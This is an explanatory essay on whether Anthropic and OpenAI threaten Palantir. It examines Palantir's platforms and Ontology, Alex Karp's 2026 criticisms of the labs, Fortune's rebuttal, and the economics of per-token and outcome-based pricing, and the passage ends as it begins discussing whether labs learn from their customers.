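# Do Anthropic and OpenAI threaten Palantir's business? Fortune's July 2026 argument and the evidence

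## What does Palantir sell, and where do AI models fit in?

Palantir Technologies is an American company that sells governments and large businesses software for combining data from many separate systems and acting on it. Founded in 2003, it first wrote software for US intelligence agencies working on counterterrorism, and later began selling to businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models. In July 2026 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said on television that the two labs were a danger to companies. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replied that Karp was wrong about most companies, but that Palantir itself had something to lose.

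### Four platforms

According to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, Palantir had 954 customers at the end of 2025 and four main products, which customers can buy as a bundle.

Gotham is Palantir's defence and intelligence product. It combines data from many sources and sensors in near real time, so that analysts can pass what they find to the people who plan and run missions. Foundry does a similar job for an organisation's daily operations. Engineers use it to bring in and clean data from different systems, then build applications on top for everyone else. All of Palantir's commercial customers use Foundry, as do many government ones. Apollo installs and updates software in public clouds, on customers' own servers and on equipment in the field.

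The newest product is AIP, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which Palantir began to deploy in 2023. AIP connects large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to a customer's existing data and operations in Foundry or Gotham. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and labs usually charge by the token. Besides access to models, Palantir's *AIP capabilities* lists tools for building agents (programs in which a model works through a task in several steps), tests of how well a model performs, and automations that run across a customer's processes.

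### The Ontology

Foundry, Gotham and AIP all work through what Palantir calls the Ontology. Palantir's *Ontology building* briefly defines it as an "operational layer for the organization". This is a shared model of the things a customer deals with, how those things relate, what people may do to them, and who is allowed to do it.

Palantir's *Core concepts* compares most of the vocabulary to parts of a spreadsheet. An object type, such as "customer order", corresponds to a table. A single order is an object, or a row, and its due date is a property, or a column. A link joins one object to another, such as an order to the production run that will fill it. Functions are code that takes objects as input and returns a result, such as a forecast.

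An action type, which has no such counterpart, is a defined set of changes that a user can make in one go. Rescheduling a factory job, for example, might change its date, move it to another production line and notify the shift manager. Palantir's *The Ontology system* calls objects the "nouns" of an organisation and actions the "verbs". An airline's objects would include flights, aircraft and crews, while a hospital's would include patients, beds and nurse schedules. Actions distinguish the Ontology from a database built for reports because they can send decisions made in Palantir's software back to the systems that run the factory or the ward.

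Permissions apply to both. According to Palantir's *Permissions*, a person who submits an action must be able to view the objects it changes and the data behind them. They must also meet the action's submission criteria, which can require a particular user or group and can depend on the values entered. By default, new object types accept edits only through actions. Agents are subject to the same system and get their rights from either a human user or the project they belong to.

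Palantir's software can keep an audit record of changes. Palantir's *Action log* says each entry records who submitted the action, when, which objects it changed, which outside systems it called and whether anyone later reversed it. The customer has to turn the log on for each type of action, and it omits earlier actions, failed attempts and edits made by any other route. Separate features cover some of these gaps, but how complete the record is depends on how carefully the customer sets it up.

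### One request, step by step

A late delivery at a factory shows how the parts fit together. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?* works through the case of Onyx, a fictional maker of medical equipment whose supplier of raw material for surgical masks runs into trouble. The case is invented, so it is evidence of how the software should work and not of how well it does. Palantir's *Tools* supplies the detail of what a language model can do inside AIP. Put together, the request runs roughly like this:

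1. Onyx has already connected its supplier, warehouse, factory, distribution and customer systems to its Ontology. The raw material, the mask production and the customer orders exist there as linked objects.
2. An operations manager asks which customer orders the shortage will delay. The language model does not roam through the company's databases. It has a set of tools, chooses one and fills in the inputs. Here it would use a query tool that covers only the object types someone at Onyx has allowed, and, to save tokens, only selected properties. The query starts at the raw material and follows the links to mask production, then to every outstanding order that depends on it. Sensitive items such as financial figures stay hidden by default as more teams join in.
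3. The next question is what to do about it. Onyx's forecasting models, allocation models and production optimisers work out the effect of using other materials. These are mostly conventional programs, which the language model can call as functions. The arithmetic matters because syringes and gloves use some of the same materials. The results go into a "scenario", a walled-off part of the Ontology where a proposed change has no effect on the real one.
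4. An agent named Disruption Bot searches the company's data, along with reports on how Onyx handled earlier disruptions, and proposes a plan for reallocating material.
5. A human analyst reviews the plan. Whoever builds an agent in AIP can set an action to run automatically or only after a user confirms it. Onyx by default lets its agents prepare actions but not carry them out, and may later drop the human check for processes that it has tested and trusts.
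6. Once the analyst approves, the software writes the decision back. The warehouse system receives an update through its programming interface. Three ERP systems (enterprise resource planning, the software that typically holds a company's orders, stock and accounts) receive theirs through connectors that respect each system's own safeguards. The production planning system gets a file, which it loads in its own time.

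The language model interprets the question, chooses the tools and drafts a plan. Ordinary software follows links, runs the optimiser, checks rights and updates five other systems, and somebody had to set all of that up beforehand. This division is the main reason to think that a better model from a lab does not by itself replace Palantir. It also means that Onyx could in principle swap one lab's model for another's and keep the rest. The swap might make the system slower, because AIP's faster way of letting a model use tools, in which it can call several at once, works with only some models. The slower way works with every available model but allows only one tool at a time.

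### From pilot to contract

Forward-deployed engineers, supplier's staff who work inside a customer's organisation and fit the software to its work, have traditionally done much of the setup. Palantir says in its annual report that embedding people this way helps the customer with difficult problems and shows Palantir what to build next. It now also offers an agent that does some of this work, called AI FDE after the engineers' initials. On its third-quarter earnings call, Palantir (2026) said that US service members can use the agent to connect old sensors and other equipment within hours and without help. That is good for Palantir's costs, but it could also be a warning, because if AI makes the connecting work cheaper for Palantir, it probably does the same for competitors and customers' own programmers.

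Palantir usually wins a customer by showing the product on that customer's own problem. It runs boot camps, where it builds working applications on the customer's real data within days, and short pilots, which are often free or cheap. Palantir says a full sale usually takes six to nine months, and a year or more for some buyers, because a purchase this large tends to involve senior managers and several layers of evaluation. Contracts generally run for one to five years, though many customers can end them early on notice. Growth then comes largely from selling more to existing customers. The three largest in 2025 had been with Palantir for ten years on average.

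On the same earnings call Palantir gave four examples of pilots that had turned into much larger contracts by the third quarter of 2026.

| Customer | How it began | Annual contract value by the third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial materials company | Pilot of nearly $3 million, second quarter of 2026 | $29 million |
| Global athletic company | Pilot of $1.6 million, first quarter of 2026 | About $21 million |
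| Global home appliance company | Pilot of $1 million, second quarter of 2026 | $15 million, after a first step at $3 million |
| Apparel company | An event called an AgentCamp, then a pilot of $2.5 million | $11.5 million |

These cases suggest that the sales cycle can be much shorter than it used to be, but Palantir picked them, and it warns investors in its annual report that some pilots have produced little or no revenue. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Ryan Taylor, Palantir's chief revenue officer, had said some customers were signing first deals of $80 million to $96 million within months.

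Palantir seeks out large and risky installations. It reasons in its annual report that high costs, long sales cycles and a real chance of failure keep smaller technology firms away. This seems right for small firms, but it is a weaker defence against OpenAI or Anthropic, which have the money to spend months on a difficult customer. Palantir acknowledges that larger competitors could bundle products or sell at zero or negative margins to keep buyers from choosing its platforms.

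### The labs as suppliers and rivals

Palantir does not develop its own large language models. The Information (2026) noted in August that Palantir makes its money from software that works on top of other companies' AI, and that its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $22 million. The labs and their cloud partners pay to train the frontier models that Palantir uses.

At the start of December 2026, the models Palantir listed for use in AIP included OpenAI's up to GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's up to Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 and Grok 4.7 from Elon Musk's xAI. The list did not include Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public line, so Palantir's customers do not automatically get everything a lab sells. Several models are available through more than one provider. AIP can reach Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic directly or through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud.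 This gives customers some protection if one connection fails, but none if Anthropic withdraws the model. Suppliers also retire older models, and customers must move workflows built on them to a replacement by a deadline.

The same list includes open-weight models, whose trained parameters users can download and run on their own machines. Palantir hosts some of these, including versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Others, such as China's DeepSeek and Kimi, come through Amazon. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, whether Palantir or a customer, can keep using it without the developer's servers, so these models are the obvious fallback if relations with a lab deteriorate.

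Palantir has also acted as a sales channel for a lab. Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had served the US government through Palantir for more than a year (*Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision*). Palantir's customers used Anthropic's models to find patterns in large volumes of classified data. Such an arrangement gives the lab access to buyers it would struggle to reach alone, and gives Palantir a strong model.

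The labs are Palantir's rivals because they can also sell to its customers directly. AIP's "bring your own model" option lets customers connect their own models, or an account they already have with a provider, and use them throughout Palantir's tools. A customer with such an account already deals directly with the lab. If the lab then offers to connect the model to the customer's data and build the agents too, the customer has to decide how much of the work in the Onyx example it still needs Palantir to do.

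In its annual report from early 2026, Palantir describes its main competition as the software that potential customers try to build themselves, followed by large enterprise software companies, government contractors and system integrators (firms that assemble other companies' technology for a client). The report does not name any AI lab as a competitor, but the labs could still be competing with Palantir. A system that a customer builds with Claude or GPT would count as in-house development under Palantir's description, even though a lab supplied the hardest part.

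Several of the report's risk warnings are worded generally but fit the labs closely. A third party that develops competing software may stop supporting Palantir's platforms. Suppliers may end or decline to renew their licences, including over reputational concerns. Relying on technology that competitors can also license could make it harder for Palantir to distinguish itself. Outside AI can also produce false statements about a customer's data, and Palantir might be blamed for them. The warnings show that Palantir considers dependence on outside technology a material risk. They are weak evidence that any lab plans to cut Palantir off, because companies have to list such risks whether or not they expect them to happen.

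Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, discusses how the insurer AIG automated its underwriting. On the third-quarter call, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told investors that Palantir and AIG had built the entire workflow and that it runs in AIP. If he is right, the work Anthropic described to prospective shareholders depends on Palantir's software.

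## What did Karp say, and how did Fortune answer him?

Sankar's remark about AIG echoed Karp, who told the business channel CNBC in June that most of what Anthropic talks about in public runs on Palantir. Karp's best-known attack on the labs, which Kahn answered, came on 1 July, but an interviewer had asked him directly in June whether the labs could replace Palantir.

### The June remarks

In the first week of June, Palantir held an event for customers outside San Francisco. Bratton (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Pounces On Anthropic Spending Backlash* that Karp called it foolish to deal directly with AI firms instead of going through a company like Palantir. He said customers who went to a lab would learn that "they don't care about you at all" and would pay a lot for tokens without understanding how the product helped them. Palantir's forward-deployed engineers would instead build applications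 that use several developers' models and show what each one costs.

Ted Mabrey, who runs Palantir's commercial business, told Bratton that the number of customers worried about token costs had risen sharply in the previous six weeks. Bratton had also heard customers complain about Palantir's own prices, which can reach tens of millions of dollars a year at large firms. Mabrey said the software was worth it, as did other customers.

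On 10 June the CNBC interviewer Sara Eisen put Wall Street's question to Karp. Could the models from Anthropic and OpenAI replicate what Palantir does? According to the transcript *Alex Karp* (2026), he replied that it was a real question but that "no one in enterprise factually is worried". He then gave several reasons:

- Language models deal in probabilities. That suits investing, where being right slightly more than half the time is enough, but not making a car part or aiming a missile.
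- The labs' engineers are very good, but they do not talk to large organisations or understand the technical problem.
- The labs see no need to solve a customer's problem today because they expect future AI to solve everything. Karp called this attitude "largely religious".
- Their attempts to copy Palantir's way of working with customers are "a complete farce", because the people they send solve the easiest problems that sell tokens. newscontroller (2026), a blog that reposts news, identified the target as OpenAI's new deployment company.

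This is a weak answer to the question. Customers have little reason to worry about someone replicating Palantir, since a good substitute would give them another supplier, but shareholders would lose. The point about probabilities also applies to AIP, which runs on the same models. That point helps Palantir only if the conventional software around the model makes the difference, as it does in the Onyx example, and if the labs cannot build or buy something similar.

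According to the summary in *CNBC's interview with Palantir CEO Alex Karp June 10th 2026* (2026), Karp said that for the next seven years the value lies in implementation, not in the models, so he did not claim a permanent advantage for Palantir. He also told Eisen that companies were "fed up" with the labs and that this "drives our commercial business", which gave him a commercial reason to encourage the complaint he was reporting.

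### The interview of 1 July

Karp returned to CNBC on 1 July to discuss a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia on "sovereign AI", Palantir's term for AI where the customer controls the data, model weights (trained parameters) and computing. Farrell (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn't hold back in interview* that he instead spent about 20 minutes off script. The transcript *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026) covers about the first seven minutes. Together with the June remarks, it contains three separate claims.

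**Tokens bring no value.** Karp said that his customers were "livid" about paying for tokens that did nothing for them. He argued that someone who could make a customer $1 billion would ask for a share of it, say 30%, and asked why the labs charge for tokens if their product is so valuable. This is a case for outcome-based pricing, which means charging for a finished task or a share of the value it creates.

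Karp accused the labs of taking their customers' know-how. He calls it "alpha", an investor's word for returns above the market's, which he uses for whatever gives a company its edge. He made at least three versions of the accusation. The strongest is that the labs are stealing alpha. A milder version is that alpha could pass into a lab's model. The weakest is that customers lack clear answers to basic questions, such as who owns the data, where the lab stores it and whether the lab plans to enter their business. The weakest version is by far the easiest to defend, because it requires no evidence that any lab has taken anything.

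**Karp argued that the labs do not understand complex organisations**, a case he had made most fully in June. In July he added that a language model needs an "application layer" such as Palantir's Ontology to be safe and precise enough for a factory or a battlefield. He also asked whether the United States was really going to leave military decisions to the consensus view in Silicon Valley.

Karp's main evidence for customers' anger was what they told him in private. He said many did not want to speak publicly, which may well be true but makes his claim hard to check. He was fairly open about his own interest. He said "I'm profiting from this" and called his claim "slightly self-centered" when he argued that customers need a model, an application layer and computing power together. In March, he had told Fortune (2026) that "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (large language models), referring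 to the Defense Department's use of Claude.

He also praised the people he was attacking. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) noted that he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "historic figure" and said he had never seen anything like the company's success. That is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Customers can overspend on a new technology for a while, but such fast growth suggests that many of them think they are getting something of value.

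Karp soon had supporters, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and longtime critic of Anthropic, and Jason Calacanis, an early investor in Palantir. The Stack noted an irony in Karp's warning about dependence, since some Europeans fear lock-in with Palantir itself, where cost and disruption keep a customer from leaving a supplier. Palantir responds that it wins contracts on merit and uses open data standards.

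### Kahn's column of 7 July

Kahn (2026) argues in the headline of *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI* that Karp is wrong about "most enterprises", but adds, "That doesn't mean he doesn't have something to lose". In the column, Kahn allows that Karp has a point, but "only if you squint", and describes much of the interview as "self-serving, inaccurate, or contradictory—or all three".

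Kahn starts with tokens. He concedes that many large companies are worried about poor returns and high bills, especially when they run the most advanced models as agents. But he says some do report value, particularly in software development and customer service, while the others have often neglected their most important uses for AI or failed to redesign their work around it. If he is right, "no value" is false as a general statement, and customers are partly to blame for poor returns. On pricing, Kahn replies that charging by use is normal for a general-purpose technology such as electricity, and that Karp was recommending Palantir's own way of charging.

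Kahn also accuses Karp, less convincingly, of two contradictions. He says that worried companies cannot be "chillaxing", as Karp described them. But Karp was probably being sarcastic, since he called the same customers livid a few minutes later. Kahn also argues that a company afraid of losing its know-how should be even more afraid of letting a lab carry out whole tasks. This objection is fair if Karp wanted the labs to sell that way, but he may only have meant that charging by the token shows a lack of confidence in the product.

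The reply on know-how is the core of Kahn's case about most companies. It runs as follows:

1. The leading AI vendors have policies under which they have no direct access to business customers' prompts, outputs or data, and do not train models on them unless the customer opts in.
2. OpenAI and Anthropic do use anonymised customer data for economic research, but only from their consumer services and direct connections. Most large companies reach the models through Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud, which this research does not cover.
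3. The labs are unlikely to enter most of their customers' industries. Kahn's examples are the crop processor Archer-Daniels-Midland and the aircraft maker Boeing.
4. So for most large businesses, especially those outside technology, "what Karp is claiming is nonsense".

The first two premises concern what the labs promise, and the third concerns what the labs probably want. Together they are a reasonable answer to the charge of theft. They are less effective against the most modest version of Karp's claim, in which customers want a way to check and get only a written policy.

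Kahn then makes an exception, under a subheading which states that "a few companies have reason to be worried—Palantir is one of them". The argument for it is short:

1. The labs have design partners, customers that get early access to new models and help to test them.
2. These partnerships often give a lab much more information about how the customer uses AI.
3. In at least one case, Anthropic's work with the design-software company Figma, a lab may have used such access to build a competing product.
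4. So companies that work this closely with a lab may have reason to worry.

Kahn leaves out a step between this conclusion and the subheading. He does not say that Palantir is a design partner, or name any lab product that competes with Palantir's. The missing step is plausible enough, since Palantir builds on the labs' models and has brought Claude into classified government work, but the column gives no evidence for it.

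A better argument, which Kahn does not make, starts from the distinction Kahn uses to reassure most companies, between entering an industry and simply building "tools that will make their models easier to deploy" there. That distinction is reassuring for Boeing, but building such tools is closer to a description of the threat to Palantir, because AIP is itself a tool for making models easier to deploy. Axios had stated the overlap more plainly five days earlier, writing that Palantir increasingly competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which companies and governments deploy AI.

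Kahn's second ground concerns the stock market rather than products. Both labs were likely to hold IPOs (initial public offerings, a company's first sale of shares to the public), and demand would be high. Large investors might sell other technology shares, including Palantir's, to raise the cash. Kahn attributes the idea to "A friend in finance", who offered it as an explanation of what had really upset Karp and some other executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella. This is weak evidence of Karp's motives. Such selling is quite possible, but it could lower Palantir's share price without the company losing any customers.

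The column closes with a joke: "Remember just because you're paranoid, doesn't mean they aren't out to get you." The word "paranoid" appears nowhere else in the column. With the joke, Fortune lightly concedes that Karp may have a real worry even though his argument is bad.

Kahn notes that many of the further accusations against the labs come from investors in Palantir, and also acknowledges having a stake as a journalist. Kahn calls the media business the best example of labs taking data to build a competing product, because they trained on copyrighted work and now compete with publications as sources of information. If anything, that stake should bias Kahn against the labs, which makes the column's defence of them a little more persuasive.

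### The labs' silence and Karp's return to the subject

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly stayed out of the dispute. Their spokespeople did not respond to Bratton in June. Higgins (2026), in *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI*, reported on 11 July that neither lab had directly responded to the criticisms, even after Palantir followed the interview with a white paper on how customers could protect themselves. An unnamed insider at one lab told Higgins that it would be foolish to react and that Karp "does well talking his own book", meaning that he promotes what he profits from. The labs also had a financial interest, since they were selling the tokens that Karp called worthless. Both were expected to go public, so a long argument about customers' data would hardly have helped them.

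The one partial exception was a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, in which Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. Some people had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Fox Business' *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* presented the post as a response to Karp, but it did not address the claims about token prices or customers' know-how.

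Karp raised the subject again on 3 August, on Palantir's second-quarter earnings call. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp celebrates 93% revenue growth as stock soars* (Fore, 2026) described him grinning and pounding his pen. His accusation had become harsher since July. According to Barchart, he said that customers were paying for the labs to move the customers' expertise into a model and then "build a competitive business that doesn't require your business, your people". He gave the labs a moral motive rather than a financial one, saying they believe they are superior and deserve to "colonize your enterprise".

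This goes well beyond unanswered questions about where data is stored, because it attributes a plan to the labs. It also contradicts Kahn's premise that they don't want to enter most industries. Karp changed his claim about tokens too. Axios (2026) reported him saying that Palantir was the only company to have shown it could "transform tokens into actual economic value". He was now treating tokens as worthless without Palantir, rather than worthless in themselves. That is easier to reconcile with Palantir's own use of the labs' models, but it conflicts with Kahn's point that companies were already getting value from AI in programming and customer service.

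An analyst on the call asked how Palantir helps customers depend less on particular models. According to the summary in StatementDog's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), the answer was that Palantir's software lets customers switch models, and that the company also helps them build their own tests and improve their own weights.

Later that month Fortune (2026) ran a commentary supporting Karp, written by the head of a software firm whose technology is used in US defence programmes. The writer argued that people had focused on Karp's style and missed sensible questions about who owns the data, where it is cached and whether any of it goes back to the model provider. But the writer also repeated the charge that the labs "are stealing your alpha", while acknowledging that both labs tell commercial customers they will not train on their data.

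## Is paying by the token a bad deal for companies?

Karp asks why the labs charge for tokens if their models are so valuable. The ordinary commercial reason is that sellers can rarely charge as much as a product is worth to the buyer, and a customer whose AI works well usually benefits from this. Paying by the token becomes a bad deal when the AI often fails or when employees use it for things that hardly matter.

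### The electricity analogy

Kahn's comparison with electricity is a good reply to Karp because it shows that a low price per token doesn't mean tokens are worthless. Electricity is very valuable, but competition or regulation usually keeps its price much closer to the cost of supplying it than to what people would pay rather than go without it. Kahn adds that Microsoft charges a set amount for Office and doesn't ask for a share of the deal that a good PowerPoint deck helped to win.

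The analogy with electricity is weaker on cost control. A kilowatt-hour is the same from any supplier, and the owner of an oven can work out roughly what an hour of baking will cost. Tokens from different models are not equivalent, and a company that uses agents does not directly choose how many it buys, so it doesn't know in advance what a task will cost. A typical example is AIP Analyst, a Palantir agent that answers questions about a customer's data. According to Palantir's *Compute usage with AIP Analyst*, the agent sends the conversation and the results of earlier searches back to the model at every step, so a question costs more at the end of a long session than at the beginning. 张, in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, reported that agents had tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token kept falling.

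Kahn also objects that outcome-based pricing would involve a lab more deeply in the customer's work. To charge a share of the value, the lab would have to know how each task turned out and what it was worth, and would probably want some control over the process. Kahn adds that customers usually outsource only tasks they see as non-core. The argument seems right, but it applies equally to Palantir and its forward-deployed engineers.

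### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an agent to settle disputed invoices. The prices below are real, but the token counts, success rates and values are invented.

Each attempt takes 400,000 input tokens, spread over many calls to the model, and 20,000 output tokens. DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Ignoring discounts for repeated input, an attempt costs $1.20 plus $0.30, or $1.50. If the agent succeeds three times out of four, then:

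Cost per successful task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate = $1.50 ÷ 0.75 = $2.00

Now suppose that each settled dispute is worth $20 to the company. Under outcome-based pricing, the seller takes the 30% that Karp suggested, or $6 per success, and charges nothing for failures. For 1,000 attempts, the two bills look like this:

| Success rate | Value to the company | Token bill | Token cost per success | Outcome-based bill |
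|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $15,000 | $1,500 | $2 | $4,500 |
| 25% | $5,000 | $1,500 | $6 | $1,500 |
| 10% | $2,000 | $1,500 | $15 | $600 |
| 0% | $0 | $1,500 | – | $0 |

A customer that pays by the token pays even when the work fails, while an outcome-based fee shifts that cost to the seller. The customer's bill is the same under both at a success rate of 25%. Above that rate, the outcome-based fee is higher, and the difference works like an insurance premium against failure. At a success rate of 75%, the premium is $3,000.

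Which pricing is the better deal also depends on the value of the task. If each settled dispute were worth $200, the token bill would still be $1,500, but the outcome-based bill at 75% success would rise to $45,000. In Karp's example, a customer that gained $1 billion would owe $300 million. A company confident of such a gain would much rather pay for the tokens.

A lab has reason to avoid outcome-based pricing because it would lose money on failures it did not cause, such as those due to a customer's messy records, and the customers with the least promising tasks would be the keenest to sign up. A complaint close to Karp's is still fair, because a lab that charges by the token earns more when its model is long-winded or has to try again, while a seller paid by results wants to use as few tokens as possible. Competition between labs limits this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

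Neither bill includes the cost of finding the failures. If an employee on $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each result, that adds $1 per attempt. The Indiana Office of Technology lists GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, so an attempt would cost $0.14. Even if the model succeeded only 35% of the time, each success would cost $0.40 in tokens, a fifth of the figure for Sonnet. With checking included, each success would cost nearly the same, at $3.26 for GPT-5 mini and $3.33 for Sonnet. Wrong answers that nobody catches could cost far more than either amount.

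### How Palantir charges

Kahn writes that charging a percentage of the value is "how Palantir prices its offerings". Karp later made a similar claim in a letter to shareholders, which The Next Web's *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp* dates to 3 August. He says in the letter that Palantir is paid "as a derivative of value creation" and not for "clicks or tokens or chats" (reprinted in Evans, 2026, *Can Palantir CEO Alexander Karp Overhaul Software Industry’s Behavior?*).

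The contract terms in Palantir's annual report are more conventional. Palantir sells subscriptions to software that it hosts, licences for software on customers' own systems, and professional services. Its prices are "generally fixed". Contracts can include variable amounts based on set criteria, so some may well tie a fee to results, but this is not the norm. Palantir generally recognises revenue evenly over the contract term. A subscription at a fixed $12 million a year would add about $1 million a month to revenue, whether the software saved the customer $5 million or $500 million.

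Palantir bears much of the cost of failure during its free or cheap pilots. After that, a customer on a fixed fee pays whether or not the software is useful, though many customers who cancel early can get back part of what they prepaid. At the end of 2025, Palantir expected $4.1 billion from contracts that customers could not cancel, excluding contracts of a year or less. The total would be $11.2 billion if customers took up every option and nobody cancelled. Palantir's warranty covers whether the software works as documented, not whether the customer makes money from it.

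Karp's phrase most plausibly means that Palantir negotiates its fixed fees with the customer's gains in mind, and raises them when the work expands. Barchart quotes him saying that when Palantir solves problems that really matter to a business, "then they pay you a lot more". Average revenue from its 20 largest customers rose 45% in 2025, to $93.9 million. So value affects what customers pay, but mostly through later deals, and Kahn seems to have taken Palantir's sales pitch too literally. In the invoice example, a fixed fee of $3,000 for 1,000 attempts would come to $4 per success at a 75% success rate and $12 at 25%. The customer would bear the cost of failure, as it does with tokens, but would know the bill in advance.

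Palantir also meters tokens. AIP Analyst converts them into compute-seconds, Palantir's unit of computing use, at a rate that depends on the model. AIP Logic, a tool for building automated workflows, adds four compute-seconds each time a step in the workflow runs a model and eight each time the model calls a tool, according to Palantir's *Compute usage with AIP Logic*. A run with two such steps and one tool call uses 16 compute-seconds on top of the tokens, or 24 if the model makes the call twice. Repeated attempts add to the customer's usage, much as they would on a lab's bill.

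Palantir tells customers with enterprise contracts to speak to their representative before doing these sums, so a large customer may have negotiated different terms. Redress Compliance's *Palantir White Paper AI Platform Licensing* lists compute-seconds as one of three things Palantir bills for, and warns that buyers who budget only for the pilot face unexpected costs when they expand. Redress Compliance is a licensing consultancy, so it benefits from such warnings, but Palantir's own documentation supports the point about metering. Karp's statement that Palantir does not get paid for tokens is doubtful for at least some customers. A fixed fee also does not buy unlimited use. According to Palantir's *LLM capacity management*, AIP caps tokens per minute for each model, following the limits that model providers set.

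### What companies spend, and what they get

The evidence on costs is much better than the evidence on returns. Kahn says some companies report getting value, but he gives no measurements of it. ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) reported in July that costs were rising without a similar rise in productivity. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that a senior Uber executive said AI was not producing clear productivity gains compared with its cost. None of these sources compares similar teams with and without AI, so they can't settle how much value companies get. They do count against the stronger claims that tokens bring nothing or that the gains are obvious.

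Spending is an imperfect measure of value, because some companies rewarded employees just for using AI, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, and an internal leaderboard tracked its 250 heaviest users. Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some set agents to hours of pointless research to climb the rankings, according to 龙, in *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*. Some waste is less deliberate. Cox (2026) obtained leaked audio from the consulting firm Accenture in which converting PDFs into presentation slides came up as a big source of token use (*The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*).

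Companies then changed course because of the bills. Uber spent its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months and capped each employee at $1,500 a month. Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that by mid-June Meta and AT&T were also limiting employees' use and Amazon had scrapped its own leaderboard.

These cases are unusual. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, talked to more than 50 business customers at a conference, by phone and over Slack. According to 龙's summary of the findings, most of the companies had set hard caps, but SemiAnalysis blamed the worst overspending on bad incentives and loose management, and thought the media had greatly exaggerated the problem. People at an AI conference probably come from companies keener on AI than most, so the sample is better evidence of how heavy users behave than of how businesses behave in general.

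SemiAnalysis also used figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and expenses. They show how misleading the headline numbers can be:

- The top 1% of Ramp's customers spent about $90,000 per employee a year on AI. This matches the widely reported figure of $7,500 a month, which describes only the heaviest users.
- The top 10% spent about $7,300 per employee a year.
- The median customer spent $136 per employee a year.

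At $136 a year, tokens are too small an expense to be a very good or very bad deal. Ramp's customers tend to use more technology than ordinary businesses, so the typical company may spend even less.

The caps vary widely. One large American defence manufacturer allows $250 per person a month, which some heavy users exhausted in four days, while the software company Workday and the payments company Stripe allow around $2,000. Blake (2026) reported in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* that Apple had cut some engineers' allowance in October from $300 to $200 a day. The lower allowance is still about $4,000 in a month of 20 working days, and a company would hardly allow that if it thought tokens brought no value. 张 reported that the data-software company Databricks sets no limit for its engineers.

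One of the three largest American airlines ties its token budgets to the revenue it expects from each project, which connects token spending to value without giving an AI lab a share. For a project expected to bring in $10 million, the finance department might approve $1 million in total spending, and the team decides how much of that to spend on tokens. The airline still loses money if the project fails, but it has to estimate what the work is worth before starting.

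Prices could also rise. Landymore argues that the labs are subsidising tokens to attract customers, so today's prices could be the lowest they will ever be. An increase would be a serious problem for a company that had built its work around one expensive model, but less so for a company that could easily switch.

### Where complaints about cost send buyers

Most of the companies in these reports responded with caps, cheaper models or both. Blake reported that AT&T had cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56% by sending work to cheaper models, and that it wanted open-source models to handle 60% to 70% of the work, up from 40%. This gives some support to Karp's claim, reported in Star-Telegram's *Palantir CEO has a blunt verdict on OpenAI and Anthropic*, that customers are moving to open-weight models.

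But a cheaper model can come from the same lab. A large travel-technology company switched its employees' default model from Anthropic's Opus to the cheaper Sonnet. At a Dutch consumer-goods and health-technology company, employees draft ideas in a version of Microsoft's Copilot that does not count towards their AI budget, then finish the work in Claude or OpenAI's Codex. In both cases the labs may earn less per task but keep the customer.

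Palantir could benefit from some of this. Executives at Palantir and the software company Box said demand for moving simple tasks to cheaper models was growing quickly, according to 张. Palantir advises customers to use smaller models for routine work and to turn settled procedures into ordinary code, so that intermediate data never reaches the language model. If such code cut the input in the invoice example from 400,000 tokens to 100,000, the cost of an attempt would fall from $1.50 to $0.60. But customers can write the code themselves, and Microsoft, Databricks and the start-up Factory sell tools for limiting AI costs.

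It is harder to show that the complaints have brought Palantir many new buyers, because its US commercial revenue was already growing 133% a year in the first quarter of 2026, before Mabrey noticed the sharp rise in customers worried about token costs. Growth reached 149% in the second quarter, so the complaints could explain part of that increase, but not the rapid growth overall.

The complaints are also often about coding tools, which are not Palantir's main product. SemiAnalysis estimated that programming accounts for more than 70% of annualised revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An Uber engineer who hits the monthly cap needs a cheaper coding model or a bigger allowance, and a data platform costing millions of dollars a year would not help much. Palantir has a better chance with companies that want agents to run their operations. Even there, Star-Telegram points out, a frustrated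 company may sign a large contract with a lab while trying Palantir on the side. If the company runs Claude or GPT inside Palantir's AIP, the lab still sells the tokens.

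## Do the labs learn from their customers and then compete with them?

The tokens that a lab sells may also teach it something about the buyer's business. Karp calls this stealing alpha, which could mean at least four things:

- The lab trains its models on what customers send and receive, so that one company's know-how ends up in answers to its competitors.
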